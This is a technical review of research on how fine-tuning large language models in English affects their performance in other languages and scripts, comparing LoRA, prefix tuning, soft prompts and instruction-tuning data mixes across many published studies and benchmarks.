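The same formula describes both transfer and forgetting. In layers that represent an Arabic question much like its English translation, training the model to copy out the phrase that answers the question helps in both languages. Near the end of the network, where the model turns meaning into words, the same overlap makes it more likely to answer the Arabic question in English words. Nothing in the training data counteracts this, because no example has an Arabic answer.

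Fine-tuning on English barely changes some weights. The model's table of input vectors has one row per token, and the rows for Arabic tokens receive no error signal because those tokens never occur in the English text. The damage has to happen in the matrices that all languages share, and full fine-tuning can change all of them.

LoRA shifts the output for x′ by BAx′ instead. At rank 4, Ax′ is four numbers, so each matrix's correction depends on an Arabic input only through those numbers. The team also applied LoRA to only three matrices in each layer and froze everything else, including the final step that picks the word. These restrictions plausibly contribute to LoRA's better results, but limiting the size of the change can't fully explain them. When the team raised the rank to 128, which increased the number of trained weights from 2.36 million to 75.5 million, the XQuAD average rose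 from 74.1 to 76.0. Llama also collapsed on TyDiQA-GoldP after LoRA tuning at rank 64.

*Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (Liu and Niehues, 2025), a broader study, also found that LoRA gave little protection, with no clear advantage over full fine-tuning. Liu and Niehues tuned several models to translate between English and a few other languages, then tested them on language pairs missing from the training data. Forgetting depended on the amount of training data relative to the size of the model. With 12,000 sentences per language pair, scores hardly changed. At 120,000 the models began to forget, especially when writing in a language left out of the tuning, and at 1.2 million the forgetting was severe. Larger models forgot less.

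By that measure, 87,600 short questions shouldn't do much harm to a model with eight billion weights. The comparison is imperfect, because the translation data always contained several languages and SQuAD contains only English. But it still gives reason to suspect that something about the full fine-tuning run, such as its settings or its English-only answers, did more damage than expected from the amount of data.

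Liu and Niehues also tested how a model learns which language to write in. They tuned a small Qwen model with an ordinary instruction ("Translate the given sentence from...") or with a bare language marker. On English to Indonesian, which was not in the training data, the model scored 71.6 on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, before tuning. It scored 80.9 after tuning with the instruction and 72.1 after tuning with the marker. Tuning therefore does less harm if it keeps using an ability the model already has, here following a request to write in a named language. SQuAD-style tuning of a base model includes no such request.

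### Prefix tuning

Prefix tuning changes no pretrained weights. It works through attention, the step in which each token collects information from the tokens before it. The layer computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with all the keys, turns the results into shares that add up to 1, and outputs the average of the values weighted by those shares. (The three matrices that produce queries, keys and values are the ones to which Snegha and colleagues applied LoRA.)

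Prefix tuning places a few learned vectors in front of the text in each layer and passes them through the model's frozen matrices to get extra keys and values. The current token then attends to the text and the prefix together. If the prefix takes a share *a* of the attention, the output is

(1 − a) × (what the text alone would give) + a × (a weighted average of the prefix's values)

because adding the prefix scales down the shares of all the text tokens equally. Within a layer, then, the pretrained computation carries on as before, and training can only decide what to mix in and how strongly. Ten vectors of 4,096 numbers in 30 of Llama's 32 layers make 1.23 million trainable numbers, about half as many as LoRA at rank 4.

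Llama Adapter is a variant of prefix tuning that multiplies the prefix's contribution by a gate, tanh(g). The learned number g starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged at the start of training.

With Llama 3.1 8B, both methods averaged 78.1 on XQuAD, against 74.1 for LoRA at rank 4. On the six non-Latin-script languages they averaged about 74, against 71 for LoRA. Snegha and colleagues attribute this to the frozen weights, which they say preserve the multilingual abilities from pretraining, whereas LoRA and full fine-tuning cause forgetting. That conclusion is strange for LoRA on XQuAD, because LoRA raised the score in all twelve languages, though by less than the other two methods.

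### A collapse with every weight intact

Soft prompts are an even lighter method. The developer trains a handful of vectors, puts them in front of the input only at the bottom of the network, and freezes everything else. On XQuAD, soft prompts were nearly as destructive as full fine-tuning, though they should be the safest method if English tuning hurts other languages by overwriting weights. Llama's average in the non-Latin scripts fell from 60.4 to 20.7, with Hindi at 10.8 and Thai at 11.2.

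English fell too, from 79.3 to 54.5, so poor training could explain the result. Mistral 7B's scores make that explanation less likely. With soft prompts, they fell from 77.7 to 72.1 in English and from 65.4 to 61.6 in German, but from 35.4 to 1.6 in Hindi.

Tuning can't have erased anything here, because removing the vectors restores the original model, including its Hindi. A few vectors that work well for English questions are enough to stop the model from using its ability in Hindi. So a collapse in another language after English tuning isn't by itself evidence that the model has lost the ability, even when its weights have changed. Tuning may only have steered the model away from using it.

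An experiment that the team didn't try could show whether the fully fine-tuned Llama had lost its ability in Arabic. It would train the model on a handful of Arabic questions, far too few to teach it the language. If the score jumped back to about 60, the ability was still there.

The results of *XHotpotQA* (2026), a test that requires combining several facts across languages, fit the milder reading. Llama 3.1 8B scored an F1 of 32.2 untuned, with one example in the prompt, and 28.5 after tuning on the English version of the task. Exact match fell further, from 21.9 to 14.4. The paper attributes the loss to narrowing, in which the tuned model learned a useful way of choosing answers but its access to words remained specialised to English, while the untuned model kept its broader multilingual behaviour.

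### Do the scores exaggerate the divide between scripts?

If the fully fine-tuned Llama often answers in English, whatever the language of the question, it would get a lower F1 in some languages than in others for the same mistake. For example, it might answer "the University of Chicago" when the Spanish reference is "la Universidad de Chicago". The scoring script drops the English "the", which leaves three words in the answer and four in the reference, with only "Chicago" in common. That gives P = 1/3, R = 1/4 and an F1 of 0.29. A Thai reference would have Chicago in Thai letters, so no words would match and the F1 would be 0.

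Snegha and colleagues also report exact match for full fine-tuning, so we can calculate the average F1 of the inexact answers, or their partial credit, for each group of languages. An exact match always has an F1 of 1, so we subtract the exact-match score from the F1 score and divide by the percentage of answers that were not exact matches. For English this gives (84.7 − 72.1) / (100 − 72.1) = 0.45.

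| Languages | F1 | Exact match | Average F1 of answers that don't match exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84.7 | 72.1 | 0.45 |
| German, Spanish, Romanian | 60.9 | 41.8 | 0.33 |
| Turkish, Vietnamese | 42.9 | 26.3 | 0.23 |
| Six non-Latin-script languages | 16.6 | 12.0 | 0.05 |

The model's wrong answers to Arabic or Thai questions share nothing with the reference answer, while its wrong answers to German or Spanish questions usually share something with it. We would expect this if many answers were in English, but irrelevant answers would produce the same result for Arabic.

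Partial credit explains some of the divide, but not most of it. The five Latin-script languages lead the other six by 37 points on F1 and by 24 points on exact match (35.6 against 12.0), where their score is still about three times as high. Exact match can also reward answers that are the same in English. "Chicago" is a perfect answer in Spanish, and "1066" is a perfect answer nearly everywhere, so some of the 12 per cent in the non-Latin scripts may be numbers that the model would have produced in any language.

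The hypothesis doesn't explain away the Thai or Arabic scores. The untuned model scored about 60 in those languages under the same scoring, and Thai was the best of the six, so the measure isn't unusually hard on them. If overlap inflates any scores, it inflates the German and Spanish ones. The true damage there may be greater than the 6 points in the table, in which case the failure would have less to do with script and more to do with language in general. Checking this would require counting how many of the answers are in English, which the team doesn't report.

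### Arithmetic

For maths, Snegha and colleagues trained Llama on about 7,500 English word problems and tested it on MGSM, which has the same 250 problems in each language. These are the percentages of problems solved, for a selection of the eleven languages:

| Model | English | German | Spanish | Chinese | Japanese | Thai | Swahili | Bengali | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 50.4 | 26.0 | 34.8 | 27.6 | 16.8 | 23.2 | 13.2 | 16.4 | 12.4 |
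| LoRA | 36.8 | 22.8 | 24.0 | 27.6 | 19.2 | 16.8 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| Llama Adapter | 53.6 | 33.6 | 35.6 | 32.4 | 25.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 2.0 |

After LoRA tuning, Telugu fell from 31 solved problems to 2, and Bengali from 41 to 12. Script alone doesn't explain these losses, because English also lost more than a quarter of its score, and Swahili, which uses Latin letters, lost over 40 per cent. Chinese held steady and Japanese improved slightly. Since the tuning made the model worse even at English arithmetic, something more general went wrong, and we can't attribute the Telugu result to failed transfer alone.

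The Llama Adapter row is better evidence. English improved along with German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, as it should when transfer succeeds. But Thai, Swahili, Bengali and Telugu got worse, even though the model's original weights were frozen. These four languages use four different scripts, and Swahili, Bengali and Telugu are among the languages with the least text on the web. Snegha and colleagues suggest that prefix methods may not transfer well to complex reasoning without some data in the language.

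### Answers in the wrong language

*LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a wrong answer in the right language from a right answer in the wrong language. Researchers understand the mechanism behind the second kind fairly well, from work on models that had no single-task tuning in English.

*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) reports how often an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, given everyday requests in 15 languages, wrote every line of its response in the language of the request. The rate was 99.5 per cent in English, 33 per cent in Arabic, 23 per cent in Korean and 8 per cent in Hindi. It was also low in languages that use the Latin alphabet, at 19 per cent in German and 11 per cent in Vietnamese. A version of the model with multilingual instruction tuning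 scored 98 per cent in Arabic and 100 per cent in Korean.

To see where in the model the language goes wrong, the team used a tool that converts each layer's internal state into the tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. In the early and middle layers, most of the leading candidates were English, whatever the language of the request. In the last few layers, tokens of the right language overtook the English ones when the response stayed in that language, but not when the model switched to English.

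One wrong token can change the rest of a response because every later token depends on it. Nie and colleagues replaced only the token where the model switched languages, using the one that the multilingual version would have produced. The average rate of fully correct responses rose from 36.5 to 68.9 per cent, and the rate for Arabic rose from 33 to 71 per cent.

When a model switches to the wrong language, it usually still ranks a word in the right language highly. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined such switches in Qwen3-8B and found that the wrong-language token was the model's first choice 57 per cent of the time, but a token in the right language was among the top three 99 per cent of the time. Tamo and colleagues found that the final layers control the output language. By tuning only those layers, which hold 3 to 5 per cent of the weights, they got more than 98 per cent of responses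 in the right language across six languages, with no loss of task accuracy.

If the switch to Korean or Arabic is this fragile before tuning, a few thousand English answers could easily disrupt it. They would only need to push the last layers slightly towards English tokens, and the knowledge in earlier layers could stay as it was. This is an inference from models that were never tuned on English question answering, but it would explain how soft prompts can do so much damage without changing any weights.

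### The same failure in mT5

Researchers saw mT5 answer in the wrong language well before they tuned Llama on SQuAD. They called the problem catastrophic forgetting, source language hallucination or accidental translation, depending on the paper. *Why Does Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation Fail?* (Li and Murray, 2023) shows typical cases in which mT5, after tuning on English how-to articles, answers Chinese and Korean inputs with relevant text in English.

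Their explanation is that English tuning makes the model's representations of different languages more alike. They averaged the encoder's vectors for each sentence and for its translation, and found that the two averages became more similar during training. Higher similarity went with better transfer on labelling tasks, with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.91. It went with worse transfer on three writing tasks, although those correlations were much weaker, between −0.33 and −0.39.

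The difference comes from the outputs. In classification, a sentence and its translation have the same label, so the model benefits from treating them the same way. Summaries of a text and its translation have almost no words in common, and if the encoder produced identical vectors for a Korean text and an English one, the decoder could not determine which language to write in.

Li and Murray's remedy was to train on two languages without increasing the total amount of data. In title writing, replacing part of the English data with Chinese raised scores in Spanish, German and French by about two points each on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference text. Using German as the second language gave lower scores in Spanish and French than English alone. They suspect that a language with a different script and word order is better at keeping the languages' representations distinct.

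They also found that about 16 per cent of the answers in TyDiQA-GoldP are pure numbers, which are mostly the same in English. If Llama had understood the questions in other languages as well as the English ones, 56 per cent of which it got exactly right, and had written every answer in English, it should still have scored around 0.16 × 56 ≈ 9 from the numbers alone. It scored 2.4. Some passages may use Bengali or Arabic digits, so 9 is only a rough guide, but answering in the wrong language is unlikely to be the whole explanation for Llama's collapse.

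Chirkova, Liang and Nikoulina (2023), in *Empirical study of pretrained multilingual language models for zero-shot cross-lingual generation*, traced much of mT5's trouble to a simpler cause, a learning rate that was too high. As they raised the rate, the model first mixed languages and then wrote entirely in English. At a lower rate the problem almost vanished, and plain full fine-tuning became a very strong baseline. The other languages usually did best at the highest rate that still produced the right language, though English often did slightly better at a higher one. A developer who chooses settings by English scores will therefore tend to harm performance in the other languages.

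They then asked whether the English outputs were at least good answers in the wrong language. For summaries, they took mT5 at the rate that was best for English and machine-translated its outputs into the target languages. These scored 4.0 on ROUGE-2, against 7.7 for the untranslated outputs of the model with the lower rate. The high rate had damaged the content as well as the language. (Their question-answering results can't settle this for mT5, because there the same rate was best for English and for the other languages.)

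Chirkova and colleagues also anticipated the overlap problem. When scoring XQuAD, they left out every question whose answer contained a number or wasn't recognised by a language detector as being in the target language, which removed about half of the 1,190 questions. Nobody has published the Llama results with that filter. Llama's full fine-tuning scores also come from a single untuned setting, which is a serious weakness given how much the learning rate mattered for mT5.

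### Aligning the middle layers

Li and Murray's account doesn't carry over neatly to Llama. In *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Liu and Niehues (2025) tested whether Llama 3 8B Instruct represents a sentence and its translation alike. They used the model's internal vectors to pick out the translation from 997 candidates, and vectors from the middle layers did this best. Languages that scored well on this test before tuning also tended to do well after task tuning, with a correlation of 0.56.

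Tuning on a task hardly changed the result, whether the training data was in English only or in five languages. So at least in this set-up, English tuning neither erased nor strengthened the correspondence between languages.

The task was to find details such as a time or a place in a request to a voice assistant and write them out under the right label. After English-only LoRA tuning, Llama scored 75.3 in Thai, 71.1 in German, 64.8 in Greek, 62.1 in Hindi, 52.9 in Turkish and 39.2 in Icelandic. Scores did not collapse in the non-Latin scripts, even though the model has to generate its answer and copy words from the request, much as it does on XQuAD. The differences from the XQuAD experiment include an instruction-tuned starting model and a fixed output format, either of which could have helped the model keep to the words of the input.

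Liu and Niehues then trained the model to align languages on purpose. In alternate steps, they replaced the task with a contrastive objective on layer 16 of 32:

L = −log [ exp(sim(h_s, h_t)) / Σ_v exp(sim(h_s, h_v)) ]

Here h_s is the averaged vector of a sentence, h_t is the averaged vector of its translation, and the sum runs over the candidates v in the batch. The loss is small when a sentence is much closer to its own translation than to the other candidates. A few hundred sentence pairs were enough for the languages with little data.

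With five training languages, this raised the model's average accuracy at finding translations from 39 to 73 per cent, but the task score in 15 languages without task data rose only from 60.2 to 61.7. Those written in non-Latin scripts gained an average of 0.5 points. If poor alignment were the main obstacle for those languages, nearly doubling the accuracy at finding translations should have raised their task scores more. Liu and Niehues suspect the tokeniser, since averaging over pieces that don't match words may give poor sentence vectors.

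Similar representations across languages don't seem to be harmful in themselves, even close to the output. The difference between these results and Li and Murray's therefore probably isn't explained by a rule that languages should be alike in the middle of the network and different at the end. When Liu and Niehues aligned the last layer instead of the middle one, the average task score rose slightly more, to 62.0, but the gains were less even across languages. Aligning layer 8 gave the worst result, lowering the average to 58.0.

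### Donors and recipients

All the experiments so far have tuned on English or on a few languages chosen in advance. Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) varied the source language systematically in *Donors and Recipients*. They used LoRA to tune each of seven instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with up to eight billion weights, on one task in one language at a time, and measured the change in every other combination of task and language.

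Fine-tuning in one language mostly caused models to forget other tasks rather than other languages. Training on a task in one language usually improved scores on the same task in others. The average gain was 1.6 points, with scores rising in 67 per cent of cases and falling by more than a point in only 11 per cent. Scores on other tasks fell by an average of 1.6 points in the same language and 1.2 points in different ones.

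Maths was again the exception. Training on maths problems in one language lowered maths scores in the others by 3.2 points on average, which agrees with what Snegha and colleagues saw after LoRA tuning on MGSM.

The team gives each language a donor score (how much training in it helps others) and a recipient score (how much it benefits from training in others), both in percentage points:

| Language | Donor score | Recipient score |
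|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 7.14 | 9.59 |
| English | 1.26 | 3.25 |
| Telugu | 1.51 | 0.33 |
| Bengali | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Arabic | −0.02 | 1.64 |
| Korean | −3.18 | −0.72 |
| Swahili | −4.97 | −2.19 |

Training on English helps other languages a middling amount, and Arabic, Bengali and Telugu all gain a little on average from training in other languages. The team describes Turkish as a hub of transfer, and Korean and Swahili as weak both at helping other languages and at gaining from them.

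That ranking is somewhat suspect because the languages weren't all scored on the same tests. Turkish appears only in a test of social bias, where training in another language raised accuracy by 10.5 points on average. The test's other three languages, English, Spanish and Dutch, also have high recipient scores. Korean appears only in the tests of general knowledge and coding, where tuning brought little or no gain in any language. Much of the difference between Turkish and Korean may therefore come from the tests.

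Most of the tests are also multiple-choice, and the team scored those by comparing the probabilities the model gave each option. This scoring doesn't penalize a model that would have answered a Telugu question in English. The small positive scores for Arabic, Bengali and Telugu are therefore good evidence that English LoRA tuning leaves the model's understanding of these languages largely intact, but they don't show whether it still writes in them.

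## Does instruction tuning in English alone carry over to other scripts?

Instruction tuning is a better test than SQuAD of whether a model still writes Arabic or Korean after English tuning, because the model has to write whole answers. In English-only instruction tuning, a developer trains a base model on English requests and responses, then gives it requests in other languages. Instruction datasets are often smaller than SQuAD but much more varied, with requests for emails, recipes, summaries and advice, whereas every SQuAD question asks for a phrase from a passage.

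### Why varied instructions might transfer better

An English-only dataset is equally consistent with answering in the language of the request and with always answering in English. The model's behaviour on other languages therefore depends on its tendencies from pretraining and on how strongly the tuning changes them.

Tuning on a single task makes it easy for a model to learn to always answer in English. If every response is a short English phrase, the model can reduce its training error just by making short English phrases more likely, whatever the prompt. Varied instructions leave less room for this shortcut, because the model has to use the details of the request to produce the right kind of response, such as a recipe or an apology. It may then also respond in the language of the request. An obvious weakness of this argument is that the varied responses are still all in English.

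Instruction tuning may also score better because of how answers are judged, even if no more of the skill transferred. A person judging a Korean recipe gives credit for any good recipe, while exact match rejects a correct Korean answer with one extra particle.

### Llama 2 tuned with other languages in mind

The most encouraging results come from Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*. Their main model was Llama 2 13B, whose pretraining data was only about 2 per cent non-English. They used full fine-tuning on Dolly, a set of 15,000 English requests and responses written by crowdworkers. They trained each model at three learning rates and picked the best rate using quick automatic checks in English, French, Portuguese and Russian. The checks tested whether a response was in the right language, correctly spelled and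 relevant.

Native or fluent speakers then rated the answers to 30 requests in each language, from 0 to 2:

| | English | French | Portuguese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right language | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.83 | 1.77 |
| Fluency | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.93 | 1.59 |
| Logical coherence | 2.00 | 1.83 | 1.93 | 1.81 |
| Factual accuracy | 1.80 | 1.33 | 1.43 | 1.63 |
| Helpfulness | 1.77 | 1.23 | 1.43 | 1.41 |

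The model usually answered in the right language and made sense, but it got more facts wrong than in English. For example, it explained the rules of American sports well in English but often invented them in the other languages. Russian, the only language here in a non-Latin script, had the best factual accuracy of the three non-English languages. Its weak point was fluency, because the model occasionally made up Russian words. Neither further pretraining on ten languages nor adding machine-translated instructions improved factual accuracy.

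As with mT5, too high a learning rate did harm. With full fine-tuning, a rate of 0.00001 worked well, but at 0.0001 the models overfitted to English and started mixing languages. Replacing Dolly with LIMA, a carefully chosen set of 1,000 English examples, lowered helpfulness in English only from 1.77 to 1.60. In Russian, helpfulness fell from 1.41 to 0.68, and the score for answering in the right language fell to 1.07. A random subset of Dolly of similar size had much the same effect, so the cause was the dataset's size, not its content. All models trained for the same number of steps, so each LIMA example was repeated far more often than each example in the full Dolly set.

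### English-only tuning that failed

Chen, Ji and colleagues (2024) got much worse results from English-only tuning in *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*. They trained BLOOM, Pythia and other models on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 English requests with responses generated by a stronger model. Native speakers translated 50 test requests into each language. GPT-3.5 scored each answer from 1 to 3, and the team changed the score to 0 if the answer was in the wrong language.

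English-tuned models kept reasonable scores in Spanish and French but scored very low in Bulgarian, Russian and Chinese. Many of the failed answers would have earned points if they hadn't been required to be in the right language. This requirement lowered the scores of English-tuned models far more than those of models tuned on several languages.

BLOOM, which has broad multilingual pretraining, was a partial exception. After full fine-tuning on English, it was not far behind in Chinese. In Bengali, which was absent from all the tuning data, the English-tuned BLOOM came close to the versions tuned on nine languages and sometimes beat them. With LoRA, it was far behind them.

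Chirkova and Nikoulina say their results contradict those of Chen and colleagues, because wrong-language answers were rare once they had carefully tuned the learning rate. Chen and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint by its error on held-out data, and acknowledge that this checkpoint may not perform best in use.

### How many languages does the tuning data need?

Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023), in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, tested how little non-English data is needed to fix the problem. They tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA on 3,200 English conversations, then replaced 200 of them with Spanish ones. In further versions they also replaced 200 each with Russian, German, Chinese and French conversations, keeping the total at 3,200.

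When tuned only on English, Llama 2 often answered German and Bulgarian requests in the wrong language. Replacing 200 conversations, 6.25 per cent of the data, with Spanish ones made its answers much more helpful in most languages, including some it had not been tuned on. Scores levelled off at three tuning languages, and scores in English did not fall. The improvement did not extend to languages that are rare in Llama 2's pretraining text. Its answers in Greek, Hindi and Icelandic were in the right language but mostly nonsense.

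The model can learn from the Spanish conversations not to always answer in English, which it can't learn from any amount of English data. Kew and colleagues give a similar explanation, that a little multilingual data teaches the model a simple mapping from input language to output language. Two further experiments support this. With the number of non-English examples fixed at 400, spreading them over more languages steadily improved the scores, while adding more examples in the same languages helped less. Machine translations of the English conversations worked as well as conversations written in the other languages, so the gain didn't come from new kinds of request.

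How much the extra languages helped depended on the task:

| Task | What the model has to produce | Effect of adding tuning languages |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | a free answer | large gain from one added language |
| Simplifying a sentence | a new sentence in the same language | large gain from one added language |
| XQuAD | a phrase from the passage | small gain in languages such as German and Chinese |
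| Commonsense questions | a letter from A to E | no consistent gain |
| XNLI | a choice of label | none |

On XQuAD, the team started the model's answer with a fixed phrase, so that it only had to complete the sentence. The model can still lose credit. In one example, a German passage reports that two of a footballer's interceptions led to touchdowns, and a German question asks how many did. The instruction was in English, and the model answered "two" before quoting the German sentence containing the reference answer, "zwei". Instructions in the language of the passage generally worked better.

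Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 8B showed the same pattern, and both scored much higher outside English. Llama 3 8B did better on Greek and Hindi than the much larger Llama 2 70B.

### Spanish and French against Japanese and Chinese

In *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data*, Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters which languages are added to English tuning data. They used full fine-tuning on the base version of the multilingual Aya 23 7B, with 10,000 English examples and between 0 and 5,000 examples in each of two other languages. The added pair was either Spanish and French, which use Latin script, or Japanese and Chinese, which don't.

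For instruction following, the team gave the models 200 requests in each language. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5, and any answer in the wrong language got 1. These are the ratings in the four non-Latin-script languages, for a selection of the amounts:

| Test language | Spanish and French: none | 1,000 each | 5,000 each | Japanese and Chinese: none | 1,000 each | 5,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
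| Japanese | 3.46 | 3.42 | 3.37 | 3.52 | 3.69 | 3.62 |
| Chinese | 3.30 | 3.48 | 3.04 | 3.24 | 3.50 | 3.52 |
| Korean | 3.69 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.52 | 3.77 | 3.75 |
| Arabic | 3.45 | 3.59 | 3.24 | 3.33 | 3.63 | 3.62 |
| *Average* | 3.48 | 3.55 | 3.33 | 3.40 | 3.65 | 3.63 |

Spanish and French data did little for these languages, and their average score was lower with 5,000 examples of each than with none. Japanese and Chinese data raised that average by about 0.2 points. Spanish and French scored about the same with either mix. The team concludes that transfer from Latin-script languages isn't enough to improve the others significantly, and that they need training data in non-Latin scripts.

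The effect is small compared with the noise, though. The two "none" columns should be the same, because both models trained only on 10,000 English examples, but they differ by 0.17 in Korean and 0.12 in Arabic. In a third series with the same English-only training, Korean scored 3.44, so the Korean rating moved by 0.25 with no change in the training setup.

Averaging over all seven amounts of added data, from 100 to 5,000 examples, reduces the noise. On average, the Japanese and Chinese mix beat the Spanish and French one by 0.19 in Japanese and 0.14 in Chinese. It was ahead by 0.05 in Arabic, and the two mixes were level in Korean. The Japanese and Chinese examples therefore mainly helped with Japanese and Chinese, and these results are weak evidence that data in one non-Latin script helps with another.

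The results for summaries were similar. The Japanese ROUGE-L score rose from 0.32 to 0.38 with the Japanese and Chinese mix, but only from 0.33 to 0.34 with the Spanish and French mix. Korean gained 0.03 from the first mix and nothing from the second, and Arabic gained 0.01 from either.

Maths seemed to be an exception, but only because of the Korean results. With 5,000 examples per language, the Spanish and French mix solved 40 per cent of the MGSM problems on average over all eight test languages, against 37 per cent for the Japanese and Chinese mix. The team suggests that reasoning may be easier to learn from Latin-script data, but the two mixes tie when Korean is left out. On Korean, the model tuned on the Japanese and Chinese mix fell from 36 per cent to 14 at the last increase in training data.

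### The choice of base model

The difference between base models was far larger than the difference between mixes. Shimabucoro and colleagues also tuned Aya 23 35B and the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on the same data. These are the ratings for instruction following:

| Model and tuning data | English | Spanish | French | Portuguese | Chinese | Japanese | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
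| Llama 3.1 8B, English only | 4.05 | 3.38 | 3.13 | 2.70 | 2.21 | 1.71 | 1.54 | 1.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, four more languages | 4.05 | 3.71 | 3.83 | 3.38 | 2.60 | 2.35 | 1.98 | 1.71 |
| Aya 7B, English only | 4.19 | 3.90 | 3.99 | 3.71 | 3.10 | 3.48 | 3.44 | 3.31 |
| Aya 35B, English only | 4.58 | 4.44 | 4.48 | 4.33 | 3.77 | 4.16 | 4.13 | 4.20 |

(The four added languages were Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese, with 5,000 examples each.)

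Llama and Aya 7B score nearly the same in English, but Llama's score drops sharply in Arabic and Korean. If the ratings are whole numbers, Llama's Arabic average of 1.44 means that at least 56 per cent of its answers got the lowest mark, because every other answer scored at least one point higher. The lowest mark covers answers in the wrong language as well as useless ones, and the team doesn't report how many there were of each. Adding four languages helped Arabic and Korean only a little. The team suspects that Llama was pretrained on less multilingual text.

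After English-only tuning, Llama solved 58 per cent of the English maths problems, 20 per cent of the Portuguese ones and 12 per cent of the Korean ones. When the team added 100 examples in each of the four languages, Portuguese rose to 54 per cent and Korean to 34, though neither language was among the four. A few hundred examples in other languages can't have taught the model to do arithmetic in Portuguese, so it must already have had most of that ability and failed to use it after English-only tuning. The same kind of loss occurred with the soft prompts on XQuAD, where the model's weights hadn't changed.

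### Korean tasks for a model tuned on English ones

The best evidence on Korean comes from a different kind of model, mT5, which had Korean in its pretraining data. In *Deep Exploration of Cross-Lingual Zero-Shot Generalization in Instruction Tuning*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2024) assembled KORANI, a collection of 51 Korean datasets, and wrote ten instructions for each. They tuned one mT5 model on KORANI and another on P3, a similar collection of 62 English datasets, then tested both on kinds of task excluded from the training data.

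At 13 billion parameters, the English-tuned model did about as well on the unseen Korean tasks as the Korean-tuned one, provided the Korean texts came with English instructions like those the English-tuned model had seen in training.

The wording of the instructions also had a clear effect in the other direction. On the English tasks, the Korean-tuned model averaged 48.1 with the usual English instructions, 51.4 with those instructions translated into Korean, and 54.1 when the Korean instructions also followed the style of those in KORANI. Unfamiliar instructions may therefore explain some of the gap between languages in any such test.

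The team scored the classification tasks by the probability of each option, so models were not penalized there for answering in the wrong language. But the English-tuned model also matched the Korean-tuned one on Korean summaries, where it had to write the text itself. For a model that already knows both languages, training on relevant tasks seems to matter more than training in the right language. The team notes, however, that the two collections contain different mixes of tasks, which makes the comparison less clear.

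### Tuning on the target language can hurt it

It is tempting to assume that training data in the target language would beat English data. Samantaray and Jyothi (2025), in *Cross-lingual Transfer Dynamics in BLOOMZ*, found that it often did worse. BLOOMZ is a version of BLOOM that had already had instruction tuning on many tasks and languages. They trained it further with LoRA on only 103 questions with their passages and answers, and repeated this for many languages. The data was therefore a single task, although they call the method instruction tuning. They tested the models on XQuAD questions in twelve South Asian languages. These are F1 scores:

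| Language of the 103 examples | Average of twelve languages | Bengali | Telugu | Odia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further tuning | 57.0 | 64.2 | 58.2 | 25.9 |
| English | 55.2 | 60.6 | 55.1 | 31.7 |
| The same language as the test | 50.5 | 54.9 | 45.8 | 48.1 |
| German | 61.4 | 65.3 | 57.8 | 49.9 |

Tuning on the test language lowered the score in nine of the twelve languages, including Bengali and Telugu. Tuning on English lowered the Bengali and Telugu scores by only three or four points. Tuning on German barely lowered them, but it reduced the German score from 71.9 to 44.3.

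Samantaray and Jyothi attribute the losses to overly long answers. In one German example, the untuned model correctly answers "Persien" (Persia), but after tuning on German it answers "Persien, nach Ende der muslimischen Eroberung" (Persia, after the end of the Muslim conquest). Only one of the six words is in the reference, so precision is 1/6, recall is 1 and F1 falls from 1 to 0.29. The training method may have encouraged longer answers. The model was trained to predict the passage and question as well as the answer, so most of the German text it learned to produce was continuous prose.

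Odia is the big exception because the model had a different problem with it. Untuned BLOOMZ sometimes wrote its Odia answers in Bengali letters, which made otherwise correct answers wrong. Tuning on German made Bengali tokens less probable in the last layers and Odia tokens more probable. Even 103 examples in Russian, which can't have taught the model any Odia, raised the Odia score to 56.4.

These results come from single runs on one model, and 103 examples is very few compared with SQuAD's 87,600 English questions. The small loss after English tuning doesn't show that BLOOMZ's loss would stay small after tuning on all of SQuAD.

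### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement about Llama 2 seems to come from how the teams trained it. Chirkova and Nikoulina tuned the 7B version on English alone, as did Kew and colleagues. Chirkova and Nikoulina rated their model 1.80 out of 2 for answering in Russian, while Kew and colleagues found that theirs often answered in the wrong language. Chirkova and Nikoulina had nearly five times as many examples. Kew and colleagues trained for 2,000 steps of 64 sequences each, which is about 40 passes over 3,200 conversations if each sequence holds one. Repeating a small English dataset many times also hurt Russian in the LIMA experiment. Overfitting is therefore a likely explanation, but it is unproven because Kew and colleagues used a low learning rate for LoRA, a tenth of the one that worked for Chirkova and Nikoulina.

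The optimistic results also come from easier languages. Russian was the only non-Latin-script language that Chirkova and Nikoulina tested, and they warn that languages with fewer resources should be harder. Llama 3.1 8B failed in Arabic and Korean at the same learning rate that worked for Llama 2 in Russian. Findings on the Llama 3 models conflict, and the conflict remains unexplained. Kew and colleagues found that tuning Llama 3 8B on two languages made it good at most of their test languages, while Shimabucoro and colleagues found Llama 3.1 8B still poor in Korean after tuning on five. The two teams used different training data, tuning methods and judges, and nobody has run both setups on the same test.

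The teams score wrong-language answers differently, which adds to the confusion. Suppose a model answers half of its Korean requests perfectly and the other half in English. Chen and colleagues would give it 50 per cent of the maximum. Chirkova and Nikoulina would rate it as perfectly helpful, because they leave wrong-language answers out of every score except the one for language. Automatic judges can also be too generous. In the LIMA experiment, GPT-3.5 rated the non-English answers 1.52 for helpfulness, while human raters gave them 0.94.

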